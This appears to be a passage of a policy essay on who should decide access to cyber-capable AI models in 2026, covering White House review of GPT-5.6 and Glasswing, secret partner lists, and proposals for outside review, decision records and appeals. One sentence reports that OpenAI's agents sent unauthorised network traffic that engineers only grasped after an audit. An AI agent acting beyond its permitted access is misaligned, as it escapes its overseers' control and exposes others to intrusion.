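- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

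If Anthropic is right that older models could do the same work, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The government might have disagreed, but both sides would at least have known what they disagreed about.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. A source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

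OpenAI agreed to this request, although no legal order required it to. The preview began the next day with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman described approval "on a customer by customer basis" in a memo to staff, which supports Axios' account.

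OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. It had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. It said it was complying because this seemed the best path to a broad release within weeks, and it publicly objected to the process becoming "the long-term default".

According to its help page, OpenAI limited the preview to trusted partners and organisations that had an account representative at the company. It provided no application form for other users. The model was not available in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had announced no date for general release. The restriction ended in July, after about two weeks.

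### A secret framework and a secret list

In July, CNBC reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's source said the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but the GPT-5.6 preview makes their account easier to believe.

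The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported two days later, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. The White House then briefed a selected group of technology companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA took a key role in the testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

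*Trusted partners* are organisations that get a covered model before the public does. De Mooy put their number at roughly 100 in early August and found no published eligibility criteria. The executive order gives only the purposes of early access, which are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A water company could infer from these that it might be chosen, but not what it would have to prove or how it would compare with a bank. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

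The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). As of early December, no release or revision of the framework or the partner list was publicly known, though officials could have changed either without announcing it. The September White House Accord concerns the companies' internal controls and audits, so it doesn't determine who gets access.

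### Why the government has a claim to decide

The NSA may know which flaws foreign intelligence services are already exploiting, or that an apparently honest applicant is a front company. Anthropic and OpenAI usually can't learn this themselves, and the NSA often can't tell them without revealing its sources. Officials can also test unreleased models from several developers, whereas a developer can't see what its competitors are keeping in-house.

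The government is also responsible for national security. If attackers used a new model to shut down hospitals, the public would expect officials to respond and ask why they hadn't acted sooner. Voters can remove a government that handles this badly, a power they don't have over Altman or Dario Amodei.

Critics accept much of this case. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Even while protesting the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted this power to come from a statute, with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

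These arguments support letting the government veto dangerous users more than they support letting it choose favoured ones. Intelligence can reveal that an applicant is a front company, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a bank or a hospital should get the next place. A government also normally exercises its democratic mandate over companies through laws, and De Mooy points out that it has no statutory power to make developers hand over their models under the framework. Foreign users, the direct target of the June directive, have no vote in American elections.

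### Secrecy, incumbents and politics

In September, more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The government has a good reason to keep some of its tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test and foreign agencies could learn what the NSA looks for. That reason doesn't apply to the eligibility criteria for trusted partners or the number of models under review. De Mooy also cites reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

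The coalition argued that secrecy also favours the largest developers. The White House had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its August preview, so they had to plan without knowing the rules. Semafor noted that a company without a briefing might struggle to decide whether to take part. The White House could reply that only a few companies make models dangerous enough to review, and that two of the largest had suffered most from its interventions. But a smaller company may reach that threshold next year, and it needs to know the rules before it starts training.

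The administration's own Federal Trade Commission chair, Andrew Ferguson, has cautioned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A secret framework could have a similar effect without any new legislation.

The suspicion of political motives comes mainly from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Six weeks before the June directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. After the shutdown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Alignment with US interests could mean much more than fixing a weakness in the safeguards.

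However, the White House restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, which makes revenge against Anthropic a less convincing explanation. The treatment still wasn't equal, because OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept around 20 customers, while Anthropic received an order after its launch and had to withdraw a model from the public. The difference may simply reflect the timing of Amazon's report. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether the government had treated the two companies alike, and would help an honest administration defend itself.

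Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had a different objection, which was that the United States would lose the AI race if it "bogged" itself down while other countries ignored its rules. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on the day CNBC reported the new approval rule. The government can delay an American model that runs on its developer's computers, but it can't recall the weights of a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. A short delay may still give defenders useful time, but only if the government gives enough of them access.

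### Taking over a gate and reviewing it

An outside reviewer is what Bovens calls a forum, to which a decision-maker has to explain its decisions. When the White House approves a partner list, it becomes one of the decision-makers, so someone else has to review its choices.

Suppose Anthropic wants to admit a regional hospital network and the White House objects. Before April, the network could have asked Anthropic to reconsider. Now Anthropic can't reverse the refusal even if it agrees with the network that it was a mistake. Anthropic can say that the government withheld approval, while the government can say that the programme is voluntary and that Anthropic chooses its own customers. The network may never find out which of them refused it, and so may not know whom to persuade.

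If the government only reviewed access decisions, Anthropic would choose its users under published criteria, and an official with access to intelligence could object to a particular applicant. Both would record their reasons. The network could then appeal to someone who had worked on neither decision and had clearance to read the secret evidence. This would keep the advantages of government involvement while making clear who was responsible for each refusal.

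Moving the decision to the government makes stronger accountability possible, because reviewers such as courts, congressional committees and inspectors general can question the White House in ways that nobody outside Anthropic can question Anthropic. But secrecy can keep people from using these checks. Courts generally need someone to bring a case, and a firm that doesn't know the criteria, or even that it was considered, will struggle to bring one.

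### The Atlantic Council's reforms

The Atlantic Council's analysis, written after Fable 5 returned, proposes three reforms. It recommends that the executive branch start on them quickly and that Congress make them law, because a later president could easily undo executive measures.

It first proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, when a weakness becomes a national-security emergency rather than a bug to fix, how much notice a developer gets, and how the developer can appeal. Some technical details could remain classified.

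Congress would also define each agency's job. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, would supply threat information. This would separate the evaluator from the enforcer and reduce the NSA's role. The analysis concedes that CAISI is underfunded and lacks a confirmed director. It also warns that developers may stop sharing information if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown, so the thresholds for review should not depend on what they volunteer.

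In an emergency, the government could suspend a model only after making a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would have to send the finding to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The Fable 5 shutdown ended in less than 30 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The required finding would have made more difference, because the reported concern was about what attackers might do, and no harm had been made public. But this standard may be too strict. If researchers discovered that anyone could use a popular model to attack power stations, the government shouldn't have to wait for the first attack. A finding of serious and imminent harm would be a better test.

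The emergency rule also wouldn't have applied to GPT-5.6, because the government made an informal request about a model that OpenAI had not yet released. An administration that found emergency orders too burdensome could rely more on such requests, which are hard to refuse and leave little for a court or Congress to examine.

### Five questions about the framework

De Mooy's test covers reviews before release as well. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the framework:

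| Question | What outsiders knew | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA's director decides, using classified tests | Public categories of capability and a public standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no defined start or grounds for extension | A maximum period, then release by default |
| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Roughly 100 organisations, with no published criteria | Public criteria |
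| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No published appeal process | Written reasons, a route out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Very little | Yearly figures, reports to Congress, and prompt notice of restrictions |

Release by default would affect developers most directly. Under the current arrangement, a slow review does the government little harm, while the developer loses sales and its customers lose a tool. With a deadline, officials would have to finish on time or name a legal power that justified a longer restriction. An understaffed agency could miss the deadline on a harmful model, which would then be released, so the rule would work only if Congress paid for enough reviewers.

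De Mooy also wants consequences if the reviewing agency fails to report. A failure would be referred to an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

Both sets of reforms mainly protect developers. They would let a company appeal when the government restricts its model, but they describe no appeal for an organisation left off the trusted-partner list. If officials answered De Mooy's third question, a hospital would at least learn the criteria for access. But if it met those criteria and officials still left it out, it could not appeal under either proposal.

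## The argument for outside review, premise by premise

A hospital that meets the published criteria for a restricted model and still gets no access has nobody to appeal to, whether a company or the White House left it out. The case for letting outsiders examine such decisions rests on four premises:

1. Access decisions affect people who have no say in them.
2. Developers have interests that can bend their judgement, towards release or towards restriction.
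3. An outside body can learn enough to correct some of their errors.
4. Review costs less than the errors it prevents.

If all four premises are true, someone outside the developer should review its access decisions. The reviewer's power should depend on how well supported each premise is.

### How well the premises hold up

Access decisions affect people who aren't customers, such as the patients of a hospital that can't use Mythos. But being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle people to have it reviewed. When a supermarket closes a branch, people nearby lose out, but hardly anyone thinks an outside body should examine the closure. The premise therefore supports reviewing access decisions that meet the test for governance, but not every refusal.

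Developers have reasons both to grant access and to refuse it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with bills that large needs to sell access to its models. But refusing can seem safer, because people will blame a developer if a customer uses its model to attack a power station, while few will blame it for an attack that a refused applicant could have prevented.

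Reviewers have interests too. An official may well lose their job for approving an attacker but probably won't for turning away ten legitimate hospitals. Outside review is most useful when the reviewer's bias differs from the developer's. If both prefer to refuse doubtful applicants, review will correct few wrongful refusals.

Whether an outside reviewer can learn enough depends on the type of error. A reviewer could spot a case of mistaken identity from one file in an afternoon, and unequal treatment of similar applicants from perhaps a few hundred files. Finding that a developer has underrated a model's hacking ability is much harder, because reviewers lack the time and deep access it requires.

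Even insiders with full access miss things. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. An outside reviewer might have missed it too, but a reviewer can be useful without understanding a model better than its makers do, for example by noticing that nobody answered an engineer's warning.

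### What a wrong reversal costs

The premise about cost is the hardest to establish, because nobody has measured the errors that review would prevent. An example with invented figures shows what this premise depends on.

Suppose a developer refuses 100 organisations that want access to a model that can write exploits. Twenty are qualified defenders refused by mistake, and the other 80 were rightly refused. An appeals body rehears every case and admits 15 of the 20 defenders, but also mistakenly admits 4 of the other 80. The appeals body has judged 91 of the 100 cases correctly, compared with 80 for the developer.

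Suppose that wrongly admitting an organisation does ten times as much harm, on average, as wrongly refusing one, because an attacker keeps every exploit the model has written. The appeals body then prevents 15 units of harm and causes 40, so it does more harm than good even though it is more accurate than the developer.

The result changes if the appeals body can only send a case back with reasons, so that the developer checks the applicant again. If the developer admits 12 of the 15 defenders and one of the 4 others, review prevents 12 units of harm and causes 10. Binding appeals can also work in a lower access tier, where misuse of the model does less harm. If a wrong admission there is only twice as harmful as a wrong refusal, the appeals body prevents 15 units of harm and causes 8.

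Wrongly delaying a release is usually easier to correct than wrongly allowing one. If a reviewer holds back a harmless model for a month, defenders go without it for that month, which can matter a great deal, but the reviewer can then approve the release. Nobody can recall published weights or an exploit that an attacker has already copied.

The premises therefore support binding appeals in the lower tiers and a temporary power to pause dangerous releases. In the highest tiers, they support requiring a developer to reconsider a refusal and explain its decision, but not ordering it to give its most dangerous capabilities to a particular applicant. It is easier to justify letting reviewers read the records and publish their findings, since neither power can give an attacker access or delay a release.

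### A careful developer

A developer with competent, honest staff might test its models thoroughly, give access to the applicants who will do the most good and turn away the dangerous ones. A reviewer would agree with every decision, so if review matters only because it prevents errors, reviewing this developer would be a waste of money.

Many people would still be uneasy about relying on the company's good character. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published a few weeks after Glasswing began, calls Anthropic's choices reasonable but argues that relief at a company's restraint is not the same as security. Another company, or the same company under new management, might choose differently.

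The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that someone with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time without having to answer for it. On this view, a security firm that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has a legitimate complaint even while it has that access.

But suppose the review takes two weeks and changes nothing, and an attacker meanwhile breaks into a hospital that was waiting for the model. It would be hard to persuade its patients that a more legitimate decision was worth the delay.

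Most of what the security firm can reasonably ask for needn't delay any decision. The developer can publish its rule in advance, give its reason when it refuses access, and have someone independent hear the complaint afterwards. Legitimacy is a good enough reason to require these steps, even if the outcomes stay the same. On its own, it is a much weaker reason to let a reviewer delay a decision that would protect people.

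The example also depends on there always being a right answer for the careful developer to find. There usually is one when the question is whether an applicant is an attacker. But people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whose safety comes first, and the developer's care and honesty don't give it a mandate to settle that disagreement.

### A reckless developer

A developer could find the same hacking skills in its new model and put it on sale that afternoon, without inviting evaluators or signing the White House Accord. Voluntary review wouldn't cover this company, so embedded evaluators may mostly examine the developers that need them least.

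A developer that has agreed to review can also back out. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with unsupervised developers. They expect even this pressure to bind only willing developers, and think the rest will need a law with licences, compulsory reports and penalties.

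Just Security proposes regulating AI development through the supply of computing power. A few firms make the chips and the machines that produce them, and a few cloud companies rent out the chips. A government could therefore require a licence for very large training runs, or a risk assessment before a developer could rent enough chips for one. That might stop a reckless developer early, but only while frontier models need so much hardware and where governments cooperate.

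If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a regulator has only one chance to intervene. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that any good reason to supervise closed models also applies to open ones, and notes that people can sometimes remove an open model's safety controls within minutes. The reviewer would therefore have to finish before publication and judge the model as if it had no safeguards. An American law would still not bind a Chinese developer, so even compulsory review would leave a large gap.

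### Whom the public would trust

Several polls have asked Americans who should judge whether AI is safe. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, a week after the government forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. Verasight asked respondents, if they had to choose, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The US government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The margin of error was 2.8 percentage points.

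When asked about safety disputes between the government and AI companies in general, 49% of respondents thought the government should have the final say, and 16% preferred the companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports almost no party difference on this question, with 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans choosing the government.

These questions asked people to choose between the government and companies, but many would prefer someone else. In the same survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. When Gallup asked in 2025 who should conduct safety tests before release, 72% said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). People could support more than one tester.

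Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) came closer to the question of access in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 US adults whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose another option, more than half picked a partnership, either among countries or between government and business.

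Wording strongly affects these results. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the group described it. None of these questions was about who should decide whether a bank or a hospital gets a restricted model first. Still, the polls suggest that Americans would accept an independent reviewer more readily than either the government or a company acting alone.

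### Delay

A month of review can use up much of the time defenders have before attackers get an equally capable model. A Just Security article therefore proposes limiting review to a few releases. A regulator could pause a release only if the developer wanted to make the model broadly available and the model crossed a harm threshold fixed in advance. The article suggests using the threshold in California's SB 53, which is 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, or a new agency would enforce the rule and could run its own tests of the model.

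With a pause before release, developers could still train, test and refine models without waiting for the regulator. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have required them to build in a "kill switch", and critics warned that this would discourage open models. According to Just Security, a pause before release would avoid that objection.

SB 53's threshold figures describe an amount of harm, so the regulator would have to estimate how likely a model was to cause it. If a remote chance were enough, every frontier model might qualify, and the power would delay far more releases than intended. The law would also have to define "broadly available", which probably wouldn't cover an expansion from 50 organisations to 120.

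*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by the academic Andy Hall, proposes saving time by using standardised tests that developers know about in advance. Developers could then fix problems while building a model instead of entering a review of unknown length.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also say in advance which checks it had to complete before its next major step. The proposal doesn't require checking to be faster than building, but the published figures and open questions would let people see if developers kept starting new models before anyone had resolved the problems found in the last one.

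A government agency might struggle to keep up. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns that the procedures US agencies have to follow may be too slow for AI, and that agencies would first need new powers from Congress. The law granting those powers could also set deadlines for each review.

### Lack of expertise

Most people who could review a frontier developer work for one. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

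Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. The institutes would test models before and after release, try to reproduce developers' safety claims, and publish their methods and results. Building such a network would probably take years, and a developer could still refuse to cooperate unless the law required it to.

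Lack of expertise is less of a problem when the reviewer only examines refusals, which is closer to an ombudsman's work. The reviewer might need a security specialist for the harder cases, but wouldn't need a laboratory.

### Leaks

Each additional person who can read a developer's files is someone an attacker could bribe or hack. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit this risk by dividing up a *decision record*, which the developer writes before a decision takes effect. The record states who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone can still stop or undo it. The developer later adds what happened.

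An independent supervisor reads the full record. The public gets a summary that names the person who decided and states whether anyone challenged the decision. The summary leaves out the evidence and the objectors' names, which protects junior employees who speak up. The developer must also give a reason and a time limit for anything it withholds from the summary.

Someone reviewing refusals doesn't need the model's weights or any exploits it has written, so a leak from the reviewer's office would usually be less serious than one from an approved user. It could still do damage, because a hospital's application for access may describe the hospital's weaknesses. Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that a public chart of who holds which powers would show outsiders whom to pressure.

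### Capture

A reviewer may go easy on a developer that chooses them, pays them or might hire them later. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

One proposal would place a supervisor's team inside each frontier developer but pay it from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. An independent body would manage the money. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

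The supervisor could also stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. This power would take effect only once an agreed number of developers had signed up, so the first to join would not be bound alone.

Independent reviewers can still fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest of them, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore make supervisors record their decisions not to intervene, so that someone could review those decisions too.

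Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted the scheme. The scheme would also need to be extended before it could help applicants, because refusing a user isn't on the list of actions a supervisor can stop.

### A cartel of incumbents

If the leading developers ran the review together, they could use it to keep out newcomers. Hall wants to turn Glasswing into an industry-wide body that evaluates models, and warns that a badly designed one could become a cartel whose rivals have to beg for licences. From earlier attempts at self-regulation, he draws four conditions for a credible body:

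- Independent experts make the assessments.
- Companies pay a price for staying out.
- Enough companies take part that none can benefit from the system while ignoring its rules.
- Regulators, insurers or courts give the body's judgements force.

One of his examples is the institute that American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The operators' safety record improved markedly, though the industry then stagnated for decades.

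Hall would enforce the commitments through an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. If a developer publicly promised to follow the body's code and then violated the code, the FTC could take action against it for deception. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a self-regulatory group for online advertising, already works this way and has issued more than 120 compliance actions.

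This wouldn't reach a developer that had never made the promise. Hall suggests that large cloud companies could pressure it to join by carrying only certified models. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models of their own, so this would increase the danger of a cartel. Hall would give the body its own board, funding and decision-making process so that no single developer controlled it. Even then, the fixed costs of certification would burden small companies more, unless the body adjusted its demands to how dangerous their models were.

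A stronger protection would be for an independent public body to write the criteria for access. Elected officials would appoint its members, and developers would have to justify each access decision under those criteria. AISI would have a legal right to test the most advanced models, and could ask a regulator to delay a model's public release until cyber defences had caught up.

Incumbents could then lobby over the rules but not write them. But elected officials also have favourites, and each answers to voters in only one country, so a Kenyan hospital might do no better under an American body's criteria than under Anthropic's.

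### Limits on speech

In the United States, a law that required permission to release a model could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from speaking unless an official first allows it. After the Fable 5 shutdown, *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the government's order "a prior restraint or a licensing system".

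It is unclear whether model weights count as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence for an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech. The case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

Legal writers still disagree about how far the First Amendment protects AI models. One Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to its strongest protection because people build them out of expression. Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argues instead that a safety law can restrict weights because of what they do, whatever they might express. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

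Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher list four that courts have required when a licensing scheme restricts speech:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- the possibility of review by a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

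The Supreme Court developed several of these protections in a 1965 case about a Maryland board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. If the same protections applied to a list of trusted partners, officials would have to publish their criteria, answer by a fixed date and defend an objection in court.

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not protect an applicant whom a company refuses on its own initiative. But a company could adopt the same four rules voluntarily, or a legislature could require them.

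The protections should also apply to informal approval, so that an administration can't avoid them by calling its approval voluntary. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that the government imposed mandatory controls on Anthropic's models only days after disclaiming mandatory licensing.

### Why review has to cover both release and restraint

If outsiders could review only decisions to restrict access, review would discourage developers from restricting dangerous models. A developer that limited access to such a model would have to publish criteria, answer complaints and perhaps attend hearings, while one that sold the same model to everyone would avoid all of this.

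If outsiders could review only broad releases, as under Just Security's proposal, a developer would have a reason to keep its best model in-house, where it would escape review. The developer would keep the research advantage and outsiders would still face the risk of a break-in, but defenders would get no help from the model.

In both cases, the developer can avoid scrutiny by choosing the option that nobody reviews. To prevent this, a dangerous capability should itself trigger review. Once a model crossed a published threshold, the developer would have to make a decision record, regardless of whether it released the model, restricted it or kept it for its own staff.

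The timing of the review could still depend on whether the developer is releasing a capability or restricting it. A broad release is hard to undo, so review should come first. A restriction should take effect at once, with a review within perhaps 30 days, because a developer that discovers a serious danger may need to close access within a day.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that reviewers should judge how a developer made an access decision instead of how it turned out. If reviewers punish a developer whenever a customer misuses its model, the developer will refuse any customer it has doubts about. They compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Under their standard, a developer that had considered the evidence and answered objections in writing could defend its decision even if an approved user turned out to be an attacker.

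### A request to admit 70 more organisations

The table shows how the five main proposals would probably handle a request like Anthropic's in April 2026 to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing. None was designed for such requests, so the entries are partly inference.

| Proposal | Who would decide | How fast | Appeal for an organisation left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security's power to pause releases | Anthropic, unless the expansion counted as a broad release | Immediately, if the regulator had no power to pause it | None proposed |
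| Hall's industry-wide body | Anthropic, under the body's code | Fast tests for models, but no deadline for admitting users | None proposed, though the FTC could act if Anthropic broke the code |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' decision record and supervisor | A named person at Anthropic, with the supervisor able to object | Time limits at each step, of unspecified length | None proposed for applicants |
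| Independent body that sets access criteria | Anthropic, under the body's criteria | No deadline proposed | None proposed, though the body could hear appeals |
| First Amendment protections, as listed by Mark and Scher | The government, if Anthropic needed its permission | Promptly | Court review of the government's decision, but not of Anthropic's |

None of the five gives an organisation a way to challenge Anthropic's own refusal. But their best parts could form a procedure that does.

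Anthropic would decide first, because it knows the applicants and has to monitor them. It would record the person responsible, the 70 organisations, the public criteria each one met, and its estimate of how much the expansion would increase the risk of a leak. Officials would have ten working days to object to particular organisations, with reasons. If they objected to five, the other 65 could start work once the ten days were over.

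A reviewer with security clearance, paid from the common fund, would hear the five disputed cases within another two weeks. The government would have to show why each organisation was a risk, and the organisation would learn as much of the reason as secrecy allowed. If the reviewer rejected the government's objection, Anthropic could admit the organisation. Either side could then go to court.

An organisation that Anthropic had refused access could ask the same reviewer to consider its case. For a capability this dangerous, the reviewer could send the case back to Anthropic and require a written answer within a week, but couldn't order Anthropic to grant access.

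The whole procedure would take about a month in disputed cases. Anthropic's actual expansion came in June, at least a month after the White House objection became public, so the procedure would mainly speed up access for organisations that nobody objected to. The officials' concern about computing power would need a different solution, since it has no bearing on whether an applicant is dangerous. If the NSA needed guaranteed service, it could ask for that in its contract.

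Officials might also object to the total number of users. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder reach the model, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one intrusion per year is about 40%, and with 120 it is about 70%. If each organisation's chance is 0.1%, those figures fall to about 5% and 11%.

An expansion could therefore be unwise even if all 70 applicants were trustworthy, and deciding their appeals separately would not settle whether to expand. Someone has to weigh the higher risk of intrusion against the additional software that the new users could repair. The public body that sets the access criteria would be the best choice, because people outside Anthropic would bear most of the risk whichever way the body decided.
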